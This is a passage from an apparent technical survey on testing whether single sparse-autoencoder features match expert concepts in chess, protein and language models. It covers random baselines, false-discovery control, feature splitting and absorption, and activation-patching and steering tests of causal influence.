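The soft-frozen decoder's features are also not fully random, because training can turn each one until its cosine with its starting direction falls to 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any feature being able to turn far enough to point exactly at a given concept is below $10^{-315}$. But a feature can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. Under equal variance, that would be an R² of 0.36, so a soft-frozen feature can capture a fair amount of any concept. The decoder's editing score of 0.728 is therefore weak evidence that random features are good for editing.

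The versions with fully frozen parts are better evidence on editing, and they scored clearly lower than trained dictionaries in this layer. In the other two layers, the gap was only a few hundredths, but the trained dictionaries scored just 0.51 to 0.53. The editing method learns which features to copy and can copy many at once, so none of these results shows that one feature is enough for an edit.

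They propose training all three baselines alongside any new dictionary, with the same data and settings, and comparing them on each measure separately. This means training four dictionaries instead of one, and each of theirs took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. The comparison also applies to the dictionary as a whole, and a trained dictionary can beat its baselines on average even if its best pin feature is no better than a random one. Researchers should therefore compare scores concept by concept.

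### Making each label beat a baseline

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) used a random dictionary to filter individual labels. They trained a language model to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins and answer questions about what they do. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the values the model stores while folding a protein and reads when answering. The expert concepts came from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. There were 562 concepts for individual residues (the building blocks of a protein), such as binding a particular molecule, and 8,714 for whole proteins, such as belonging to a certain family.

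That makes about 152 million pairs of features and concepts, so some would match by chance. Lu and colleagues therefore gave a feature a label only if it predicted the concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. Of the trained dictionary's active features, 13.7% received a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. If chance produces labels at the same rate in both, chance accounts for about one in twelve of the trained dictionary's labels.

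Some of the surviving matches are very specific. One feature identified the histidines that bind ubiquinone with an F1 of 0.96, and another identified signal peptides with an F1 of 0.68. Most labelled features, however, detected a protein family or domain from a few residues in each member.

The rule accounts for both luck and overlap, but it is fairly easy to pass because an untrained dictionary has learned nothing, whereas each of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines could still train the parts that weren't frozen. Passing also doesn't show that the model computed the concept, since a dictionary trained on the model's raw protein input had an even higher share of labelled features, at 21.3%. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's layers with its input for the same reason. The protein model's stored values did have more features for functional sites, covering 19 of 69 active-site concepts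 compared with 7 for the input.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

A researcher who finds a hundred matching features may accept a few false ones if the share is known. The expected share of false findings among all reported findings is called the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar (2025) controls this rate in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* using knockoffs, synthetic decoys for the features.

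Each knockoff has the same pattern of correlations with the other features as the original does, but the researcher generates it without looking at the labels. A sparse probe then receives all the originals and all the knockoffs together. The score for feature $j$ is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the probe's weight on the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its weight on the knockoff. If the feature adds nothing, the two are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many features got above $t$ by luck. For a target rate $q$, the researcher picks the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

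$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and reports the features above it.

Enkhbayar applied this method to a dictionary of 32,768 features for the small language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. At a target rate of 10%, it selected 129 of the 512 features tested. The rule implies that at most 11 features had equally large negative scores.

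The guarantee requires an accurate model of how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which poorly describes features that are zero most of the time. The test also covered only the 512 most active features, under 2% of the dictionary, so it would miss a feature that fires rarely but precisely. A feature can carry information about sentiment and still fall short of the threshold, so the results don't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the tested features carry none.

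Knockoffs also differ slightly from single-feature recoverability because they test whether a feature adds information to what all the others provide. If a dictionary contained two identical copies of a perfect pin feature, neither would add anything to the other, so both would count as false matches. A feature can also pass while predicting the concept only slightly better than guessing, and a random direction that overlaps with the concept can pass because its association is real. Knockoffs work well for controlling luck across many features, but they don't replace a random dictionary or a score on held-out data.

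### A match that holds only in one dataset

A feature can beat every random baseline while tracking something other than the concept. Suppose a feature fires whenever the black king is on e8, its starting square, and the test set comes from the opening and early middlegame. Of 1,000 positions where a black piece is pinned to its king, 900 have the king on e8. Of 1,000 positions without such a pin, 300 do. The feature then predicts pins with an F1 of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.80. It would score about the same on held-out positions from the same games and would probably reappear in every retrained dictionary.

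Scoring the feature separately for positions with the king on e8 and with the king elsewhere reveals the problem. The feature is always on in the first group and always off in the second, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 in both. Testing it on endgames would also reveal the problem, because the king has usually left e8 by then and the feature would miss almost every pin.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues read the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset seemed to share a simple pattern, but its top sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. The researchers attributed this partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one dataset and recommended testing on several. They studied neurons and directions in BERT before sparse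 autoencoders became popular, but a dictionary feature can mislead in the same way if researchers test it on only one kind of input.

Splitting the data by a second concept works only for confusions that someone has thought of, and the informative cases may be rare. If nearly all pins in the data involve a king on e8, few positions can show whether a feature tracks the pin or the king's square. Researchers can build positions by hand or move only the king in existing ones, but an agent may behave oddly on boards that never arise in play.

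A second dataset can also produce a misleading failure. If a feature's score falls on chess puzzles, the feature might have been tracking something other than pins, or the agent might represent pins differently in unusual positions. Scoring the original whole-layer probe on the puzzles helps distinguish these cases. If the probe still works and the feature doesn't, the match is more likely to be wrong.

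### Does the match recur in a retrained dictionary?

A dictionary's training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If the pin feature reflects something in the agent, we hope to find it again after retraining the dictionary on the same agent with another seed, but this isn't guaranteed. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, so we can't use reconstruction error to determine which one is meaningful.

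Korznikov and colleagues showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well yet miss most of the features that produced them. They built artificial activations, each with 100 entries, from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

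In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between seeds on two image networks and two small language models. They trained each dictionary three times, paired features one to one across runs, and computed the cosine between each pair's directions and the correlation between its values. For six existing types of autoencoder, their results imply an average cosine of about 0.71 and an average correlation of about 0.57. Their own method, which searches for the best sparse code for each input instead of using a trained encoder, averaged 0.84 and 0.78.

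Individual features vary widely around these averages. On the image network CLIP, with dictionaries of 12,288 features, about 4,000 features from a standard autoencoder had counterparts in the other runs with an average cosine above 0.7. About two-thirds therefore did not recur by that standard. Choi and colleagues' method raised the number of recurring features to about 9,000.

The more reproducible features were not much better at predicting labelled concepts. On CLIP, the best single feature's precision, averaged over cut-offs, was 0.52 with the new method and 0.48 with the standard autoencoder. On GPT-2 small, both had an AUROC of 0.74. A dictionary can therefore become much more reproducible with little change in single-feature recoverability.

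Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the score can also stay about the same when the features change. They varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, and compared each dictionary with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text). For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens scored close to the reference on one-feature probing, but only 2.2% of its features had a close counterpart in the reference. A counterpart counted as close if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both picked the same feature, with cosines above 0.7. At 50 million tokens, the share was 28.9%.

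Researchers need to check that the same feature recurs across training runs, not just a similar score, because random dictionaries also score about the same every time. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder scored 0.692 on probing with a standard deviation of 0.014 across seeds, less than the 0.026 for full training. In the example with 512 dimensions, two random dictionaries would each contain a feature that correlates with the pin at about 0.19, but those two features would hardly correlate with each other. A useful test is to pick the best pin feature in each of several retrained dictionaries, then compare the features' values on the same held-out positions.

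Recurrence across seeds is good evidence against a chance match, but it doesn't establish that the feature is correct. In Choi and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true features at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for values. But each data point was the average for a whole dictionary, so these correlations are weak evidence about any particular feature. Agreement also can't show whether a feature tracks pins or the king on e8.

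A match that fails to recur is also hard to interpret. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and co-authors found that features that change with the seed tend to lie in small groups of dimensions that do recur. One run might represent the pin and the queen attack as separate features, and the next might mix them as network B did. The pin feature would then disappear even though the agent had not changed.

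Rocchi and colleagues propose a check that allows for this. They test whether a small set of features can be added together to rebuild the direction of a human-labelled concept. Passing is a sign that the dictionary has found some of the expected structure, but the check no longer requires a single feature to be enough on its own.

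## Why can an agent know a concept and still fail the test?

Chance matches make a bad feature look good, but it is also easy to make the opposite error. A network can represent pins accurately while every feature in its dictionary scores badly. A whole-layer probe can reveal this error, but the error has several possible causes. Much of the evidence about these causes comes from language and protein models, whose dictionaries researchers have studied more closely than those of agents.

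### One concept in twelve pieces

Suppose a chess dictionary has twelve narrow features for pins to the king, one for each combination of a pinning piece (bishop, rook or queen) and a pinned piece (pawn, knight, bishop or rook), but no single feature for "a piece is pinned to its king". For simplicity, this example leaves out pinned queens and assumes that the twelve combinations are equally common and never occur together. As with the ten features for a white pawn on e4, each feature scores badly alone. Its precision is 1 but its recall is 1/12, so its F1 is 2/13, or about 0.15. A rule that reports a pin whenever any of the twelve fires has an F1 of 1.

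If a concept is split into $n$ equal pieces, each piece has an F1 of $2/(n+1)$, so even a split into two lowers the best score to 0.67. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a dictionary whose features form a hierarchy, counts a feature as representing a concept only if its F1 is above 0.4. A concept split evenly into four pieces fails this test because each piece scores exactly 0.4.

Researchers call this feature splitting, and it happens because training penalises active features. If a dictionary had one feature for pins and another for rooks pinning knights, both would have to be active whenever a rook pinned a knight. A single feature for the combination represents the same information on its own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of punctuation, where separate features for commas, full stops and question marks can replace a general one.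 The direction for "punctuation mark" then remains only as a component of each narrow feature's direction.

The same penalty can merge unrelated concepts, so that a dictionary learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". The chess feature for a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3 may have arisen this way.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues add features to a sparse probe one at a time and count a split whenever a new feature raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. In one dictionary, they found that "starts with L" had split into one feature for lowercase L and another for capital L. This method can miss very fine splits. If a concept is split evenly across 64 or more features, adding the second feature raises the F1 by less than 0.03, and each later feature adds even less.

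### A general feature with holes in it

Chanin and colleagues also found a less obvious problem, which they call absorption. They asked the language model Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of various words and examined its activations at each word. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, one feature seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature that responds to "short" and its variants fired instead.

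The "short" feature also carried the first-letter information. Its direction overlapped with the probe's direction for S only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but its value on the word was about five times as high, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting this feature to zero affected the model's spelling far more than removing any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues removed everything except the feature's S component, there was no significant effect. The model therefore had the information that "short" starts with S and used it, although the S feature was off.

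The training penalty explains why. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is $s + w$. With one feature per direction, both features have a value of 1, so the penalty on total size is 2. If the second feature instead points along $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with a value of about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the penalty is lower when the S feature stays off.

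Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which they knew the true features. A general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a specific one was present in 5%, always alongside the general one. The dictionary learned a version of the general feature that was off whenever the specific one was present. This learned version has a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

Absorption therefore lowers the score less than an even split does, but it can do more harm to someone who relies on the feature. A pin feature that was active for every pin except those of queens would score well but miss the pins that usually lose the most material. A person who looked only at boards where the feature was active would never notice that it missed them.

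Absorption occurred in every dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at a time. They think they undercounted it, because they included only cases where the main feature is completely off and one other feature clearly fires in its place. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active features, and low precision and high recall in dictionaries with many. So a single-feature score partly depends on a setting researchers chose when training the dictionary.

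Nested dictionaries are meant to prevent absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. In a nested dictionary, the earliest features must also reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so a general feature still has to cover "Lily". Nesting reduced absorption on Gemma-2-2B, but it did not improve coverage on the chess network, so absorption may not be the main reason that single features did badly there.

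### Angles, days and years

Some concepts need more than one number, even with a perfect dictionary. For example, if a joint's angle is stored as a sine and a cosine, the sine alone doesn't identify the angle, because a sine of 0.5 could mean 30 or 150 degrees. Choosing a different direction doesn't help, because the angles form a circle in a plane, and any direction in that plane gives the same value to two different angles, except at its two extremes.

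Language models store some concepts in shapes like this. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, credit Engels and co-authors with finding that the days of the week form a cycle. Bhalla and colleagues found other curved shapes, which they call manifolds, for colours, temperatures and similar concepts in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The shapes affect what the model does, since its outputs changed smoothly when they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday.

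A dictionary can represent a curve with a small group of features that are all active together and whose values work like coordinates, or it can tile the curve with features that each fire on only one stretch. In either case, a single feature gives little information about position on the curve. Suppose ten on-off features each cover a tenth of the range of a numerical concept whose values are evenly spread. Together they predict the concept with an R² of 0.99. The features at the two ends each have an R² of 0.27, and the two in the middle each have an R² below 0.01.

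Tiling doesn't make an agent fail the test if the expert's concept matches one tile. A feature that fires only for Wednesday matches "the day is Wednesday" perfectly but "the day of the week" poorly, so the result depends on which concept the expert wrote down.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama's activations and found something between the two arrangements. Features covered limited stretches of each curve, but the stretches overlapped and some features were partly redundant. Rebuilding a curve took many more features than the dimensions it occupied. For calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some features for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others with information about the decade. A last-digit feature narrows the year down to one candidate per decade.

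Training may even favor representing a concept with more features than it needs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained on an artificial circle could slightly reduce their loss by covering it with more features, each active less often. It warns that dictionaries may do this at the expense of rarer features. If so, a rare concept could fail the test because a common one had used too many of the dictionary's features.

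### When the expert's label is broader than the feature

Protein models provide the largest examples of features narrower than expert concepts, because biologists have labelled many proteins by hand. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained dictionaries on a small version of ESM-2, a model that learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins. They compared the features with 433 concepts from the Swiss-Prot database and counted a match when F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

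| | Units | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,420 |
| Most that matched a concept in any layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share of the layer's total | 14% | 24% |
| Most concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

The raw counts exaggerate the dictionary's advantage, because it had 33 times as many candidates. But chance doesn't explain the matches, since a dictionary trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights matched no biological concepts, though it did have hundreds of features for types of amino acid, which are easy to read from the input. The 2,548 matching features covered 143 concepts, an average of about 18 per concept, so most concepts probably had several.

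These figures depend on a modified F1. Many Swiss-Prot labels cover a domain, a section of a protein that can be hundreds of amino acids long. One feature fired on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain. Its precision was perfect on the 45 test-set proteins with this domain, but its recall was 0.011, so its ordinary F1 was 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore compute precision per amino acid and recall per domain. The feature found every domain, so its recall and F1 both rose to 1.

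The modified score measures whether the feature reveals that a domain is present, rather than which amino acids belong to it. That is enough for someone searching for unlabelled recombinases, but this feature would be little help to someone trying to mark where the domain begins and ends. High recall is also easier to reach by chance with this score. A feature that fired at random on 1% of amino acids would fire at least once in about 84% of domains that were 180 amino acids long. Its low precision would still show that it was a poor match, unless the concept covered a large share of all amino acids.

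A similar adjustment would suit agents, because their concepts often apply for several steps in a row. If a pin lasts six moves and a feature fires only when the pin first appears, the feature's recall is 1/6 if we count every position and 1 if we count each pin once.

Features that match the same label can still fire on different things. Simon and Zou found three features that matched the same type of barrel-shaped structure, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first was specific to that type, while the other two fired on barrels more generally.

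Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the modified score to a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters instead of 8 million. They used dictionaries of 20,480 features with 100 active at a time for both models. Of 476 concepts, 233 had a feature with an F1 above 0.5 in the large model with either type of dictionary, compared with 72 or 95 in the small one, depending on the type. Short sequence patterns called motifs remained difficult, with at most 6 of 37 matched. Without whole-layer probes for the same concepts, we can't tell whether the small model lacked the unmatched concepts or spread them over many features.

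### One unit that matches a formula

A feature can also be broader than any concept on the expert's list. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) looked for logical formulas that describe single units in small agents trained by reward, including one that played Blackjack and one that landed a simulated spacecraft.

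For Blackjack, they defined a yes-or-no concept for each total the player might hold, for each card the dealer might show, and for whether the player had an ace that could count as 11. They then searched for formulas that joined up to five concepts with "and", "or" and "not" and were true when a unit was active. To score a formula, they divided the number of states where it was true and the unit was active by the number where at least one of the two was the case. This score is the Jaccard similarity $J$, which corresponds to an F1 of $2J/(1+J)$.

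One unit matched "the total is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21" with a Jaccard similarity of 0.92, or an F1 of 0.96. This is the reverse of splitting, because one unit combines several concepts. If the five totals were equally common and the match were perfect, the unit would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/5 for each total, so its F1 for any one of them would be 0.33. Yet the unit is easy to understand, because players commonly stop drawing at 17 or more. Adding "17 or more" to the list of concepts would change the result from a clear failure to a clear pass. Similarly, a unit in the spacecraft agent that was active when the left or right leg touched the ground would match "landed" or a similar concept.

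Other formulas are less convincing. Another Blackjack unit matched "the total is not 9, 10 or 11" with a similarity of 0.89, but a unit that was always on could also score fairly high, because its similarity would equal the share of hands where the formula is true.

Searching over formulas also makes chance matches more likely. Using only "or", there are 237,336 ways to join five of the 33 basic Blackjack concepts. A researcher who replaces single concepts with formulas therefore needs to score the winning formula on new states and compare its score with that of the best formula for shuffled activations.

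### Detection, separation and approximation

These cases show that a feature can match a concept in several senses. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) distinguish three levels of matching in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as a set of activations, such as all those that boards with a pin produce.

- Detection requires only that the feature fires on every case of the concept. It may also fire on other things, so a feature that is always on detects everything.
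- Separation also requires the feature to stay off for everything else in the observed data.
- Approximation extends this to activations that never occurred in the data.

Detection means a recall of 1, and separation means an F1 of 1 on the tested data. The single-feature test measures how close a feature comes to separation. A feature could pass this test and still fire on activations that no tested board produced, which matters if the agent later meets unusual positions.

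Zhang and colleagues prove that one feature with a cut-off can separate a concept only if a single flat boundary can divide the concept's activations from all the others, because the cut-off draws just one such boundary through the space of activations. Suppose a robot stores an arm's position along a line, and the concept is "near the middle". One cut-off on the position can't isolate the middle, but two features can if one fires above 40% of the range, the other fires below 60%, and both must be active. More generally, a group of features that must all be active can separate a concept as long as no other activation lies inside the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the concept's activations.

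This result explains why a concept surrounded by others needs several features, but it doesn't cover the twelve kinds of pin, where only one of the features needs to be active. If the kinds of pin lie in separate parts of the space, with other boards in between, even a large group of features joined by "and" will fail.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial two-dimensional data. For a concept that one feature couldn't separate, the best single feature had an F1 of 0.41 and a group of four had 0.85. With a different type of autoencoder, the scores were 0.46 for one feature and 0.96 for three. Approximating a concept was harder than separating it. One feature had a perfect F1 for one concept on the observed data, but after they added points from the empty regions between concepts, the best score was 0.93, even with several features.

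They also checked whether matches hold in both directions. For each concept, they found the group of features that matched it best, then the concept that this group matched best. When the original F1 was between 0.2 and 0.4, the second search led to a different concept 81% of the time. When it was above 0.8, the second search always led back to the original concept. If real dictionaries behave similarly, a researcher shouldn't call a feature with an F1 of 0.3 for pins a weak pin feature, because it probably matches another concept better.

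### Does a split concept deserve to fail?

One could defend the test by saying that a concept split across twelve features is harder for people to use. To monitor pins, someone has to find all twelve features and be confident that they haven't missed any. False alarms also add up, as they did when Tan and colleagues combined the Hidden Rules agent's bucket features.

The defence is weaker once someone has the full list of features. A program can combine twelve features as easily as it can read one, and people may cope well if the features clearly belong together. The Diplomacy experts in Yan and colleagues' study rated groups of features above single ones, and in Marconato and colleagues' theory, a block of features can share a name. Chanin and colleagues argue that the split between lowercase and capital L isn't necessarily a problem, because both pieces are easy to identify. Absorption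 is harder to handle, because nobody assembling a detector for words that start with S would think to include a feature for "short", or could easily list all the other words whose features need to be included.

The defence also assumes that the pieces reflect something about the agent, but the dictionary may have created them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide good evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that this can happen. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on each of two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. In one model, they followed a feature for inputs that start with "a". This table shows how often it fired on inputs with four different openings.

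| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The general feature split in the medium-sized dictionary but reappeared in the largest one, alongside separate features for all four openings. The model was the same throughout, so the dictionary must have caused the split.

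Peng and colleagues explain this using pets. If a dictionary has room for only one feature on the topic, that feature will fire on all pets. If it has room for two, the best pair is one for dogs and one for cats. Both include the general direction for pets, so the general feature disappears. With room for three, the dictionary can have features for pets, dogs and cats.

The number of features that can be active at once matters as well as the dictionary's size. The dictionary of 2,048 features allowed 32 active features, and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed as many active features in the smaller dictionaries as in the largest, the general feature no longer disappeared. This may also explain why Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries, which may have allowed too few active features for their size.

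Some failures have causes other than the dictionary. A single direction can't identify a position on a circle, however large the dictionary is. Peng and colleagues show that small sets of features can recover the curves for dates and colours, but such a set would still fail a test of one feature at a time. The protein results also suggest that the network matters, because with dictionaries of the same size, the large model had more than twice as many matched concepts as the small one.

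So a low score is good evidence that no single feature in the dictionary tested is enough to track the concept. It is weak evidence about how the agent stores the concept, unless the score stays low across dictionaries with different sizes and numbers of active features. Karvonen and colleagues' chess dictionaries had at most 8,192 features, and their results don't show whether "there is a white knight on f3" would get its own feature in a much larger dictionary with more features active at once.

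## Does the agent's behaviour depend on the matching feature?

A feature can predict pins on new games, outperform every random dictionary and reappear after retraining, yet still have little influence on which move the network plays. Those checks all compare the feature with labels or with other features. To find out whether the agent acts on the feature, a researcher has to change it and see whether the agent's moves change.

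### Total and indirect effects

Consider again the position in which White's pawn push to d4 is good only if Black's bishop is pinned. Let $x_0$ be the board with the black king on f8, where there is no pin, and $x_1$ the board with the king on e8, where there is one. Let $Y(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the push, and $F(x)$ the value of the feature that matches the pin. The total effect of changing the concept is

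$$\text{TE} = Y(x_1) - Y(x_0)$$

The indirect effect is what the change achieves through the feature alone. The board stays unpinned, but the feature gets the value it has on the pinned board:

$$\text{IE} = Y\big(x_0;\ F \leftarrow F(x_1)\big) - Y(x_0)$$

Researchers measure this with activation patching, which takes four steps:

1. Run the network on $x_0$ and record the probability of the push.
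2. Run it on $x_1$ and record the probability and the feature's value.
3. Run it on $x_0$ again, but when the computation reaches the feature's layer, replace the feature's value with the one from $x_1$ and leave everything else in the layer alone.
4. Let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the new probability of the push with the one from step 1.

If the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, step 3 adds $(F(x_1) - F(x_0))\,d$ to the activation, where $d$ is the feature's direction in the decoder. This does not change the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

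In an invented example, the network gives the push a probability of 0.20 with the king on f8 and 0.70 with the king on e8, so the total effect is 0.50. One feature predicts the pin with 98% accuracy. When a researcher patches only that feature, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30, so the feature's indirect effect is 0.10, a fifth of the total. The accuracy figure can still be correct, because it measures how often the feature agrees with the label, whereas the indirect effect depends on what later layers do with the feature's value.

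The result also depends on the choice of boards. Moving the king breaks the pin but also changes which squares the king guards, so part of the 0.50 may be unrelated to the pin. A careful researcher would average over many positions and break the pin in several ways, for example by moving the rook off the e-file.

### What a strict one-to-one test demands

The strictest version of the claim is that the pin affects the agent's moves through this feature and no other, and that the feature carries only the pin. That makes three demands:

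- Sufficiency: patching the feature alone produces the whole effect, so IE = TE.
- No other route: if the board changes to $x_1$ but the feature keeps its value from $x_0$, the push stays at 0.20.
- No other cargo: changing a different concept, such as whether White's queen is under attack, has no effect on the move through this feature.

The feature in the example fails on sufficiency. Such failures might occur if a second feature, $G$, also switches on whenever there is a pin. The results for $F$ would then depend on how later layers combine $F$ and $G$.

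| How later layers use the features | Patch only $F$ on the unpinned board | Hold only $F$ at its old value on the pinned board |
|---|---|---|
| They use $F$ and ignore $G$ | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Either feature is enough | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| They need both features | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| They average the two | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When either feature is enough, $F$ is sufficient, but the effect can also pass through $G$. A researcher who only tried switching $F$ off would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. When later layers need both features, $F$ is not sufficient, although holding it at its old value blocks the whole effect. In both cases, the indirect effects of single features don't add up to the total. They are 0.50 each for $F$ and $G$ if either is enough, and zero each if both are needed.

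Redundancy and interactions also make it harder to check that $F$ carries nothing besides the matching concept. Suppose $F$ responds to attacked queens as well as to pins. If another feature also carries information about the queen attack, removing that response from $F$ may not change the agent's behaviour, and $F$ will then seem to respond only to pins. Conversely, suppose $F$ carries no information about queens, but the network defends an attacked queen only when $F$ is low. Raising $F$ will then stop the defence, and $F$ will seem to carry information about the attack.

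Few features in a large network are likely to meet all three demands exactly, so it is more useful to ask what share of the concept's effect a feature accounts for and how much else changes when the feature changes.

### Features that respond to one concept and shift several

If good predictive scores reliably went with clean effects, researchers could often skip the interventions. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a set of grammar rules, so that they knew four things about each sentence:

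- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

They could also make two of the values occur together more often in training, such as positive sentiment and science.

The study compared four types of sparse autoencoder with ordinary linear probes. Three (ReLU, Top-K and SpADE) learn from activations and make different assumptions about how concepts are arranged. The fourth, SSAE, learns from the differences between the activations for pairs of sentences. The study also included the models' raw units, a randomly initialised autoencoder and autoencoders that other researchers had trained on ordinary text as baselines.

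The main predictive score, the mean correlation coefficient, averages each value's correlation with its best single feature. Probes did better than the autoencoders until the correlation between the two concepts in the training data reached 0.9. Among the autoencoders, SSAE did best or close to best, and its score held up even when the two concepts always occurred together.

Four further scores helped explain why single features fell short. The features scored high on disentanglement, meaning most were informative about only one concept. They also scored high on informativeness and explicitness, meaning simple classifiers could recover every concept from the full set of features. But completeness was low because each concept's information was spread over many features. Probes generally needed about ten features before their performance levelled off.

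From these results, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. If it failed, they thought, it would fail by not moving the intended concept enough. They took the feature that correlated best with each value, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every value's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\Delta_{ij}$ as the change in value $j$ when they steered the feature for value $i$, selectivity is

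$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

The sum covers only values of other concepts, so for the positive-sentiment feature it leaves out neutral and negative. A second score, independence, divides the same change by the amount that the features for other concepts move value $i$. Both scores can exceed 1. These are the averages when the correlation in the training data was only 0.1.

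| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Steering increased the intended value but also shifted many others. The scores divide the intended effect by the sum of the side effects, so they are lower than they would be if they divided by the average. For a sentiment feature, the sum covers eight values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that the average side effect is half as large as the intended one. A selectivity of 0.84 means that it is about 15% as large, which might be good enough for some purposes. The best individual features scored much higher than the averages, up to 1.29 for selectivity. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 lowered some averages and raised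 others.

Each feature shifted several concepts by itself. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the side effects did not come from interactions between features.

A likely reason is that predictive scores depend only on the value the encoder computes, whereas steering adds the decoder's direction to the activation. That direction can overlap with the ones later layers use for tense or domain, so steering with a feature that responds only to sentiment can also affect tense.

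The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of behaviour. It steers with features at five times their maximum, far above what ordinary text produces, and side effects may be relatively smaller at normal values. It also measures changes in what probes detect in the last layer, not in the text the model writes. But the results are good evidence that a feature's predictive scores don't indicate how selectively it steers the model.

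### Good detectors and good controls

The feature that best detects a concept may be the wrong one to steer. According to Mueller and colleagues, Arad and co-authors found in 2025 that the features that detect a concept in a language model's input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. A chess network might likewise have one feature that is high when a bishop is pinned and another that raises the probability of attacking pinned pieces. The single-feature test, applied to "the bishop is pinned", would pick the first. To find the second, a researcher could rank features by gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if a feature's value rose slightly.

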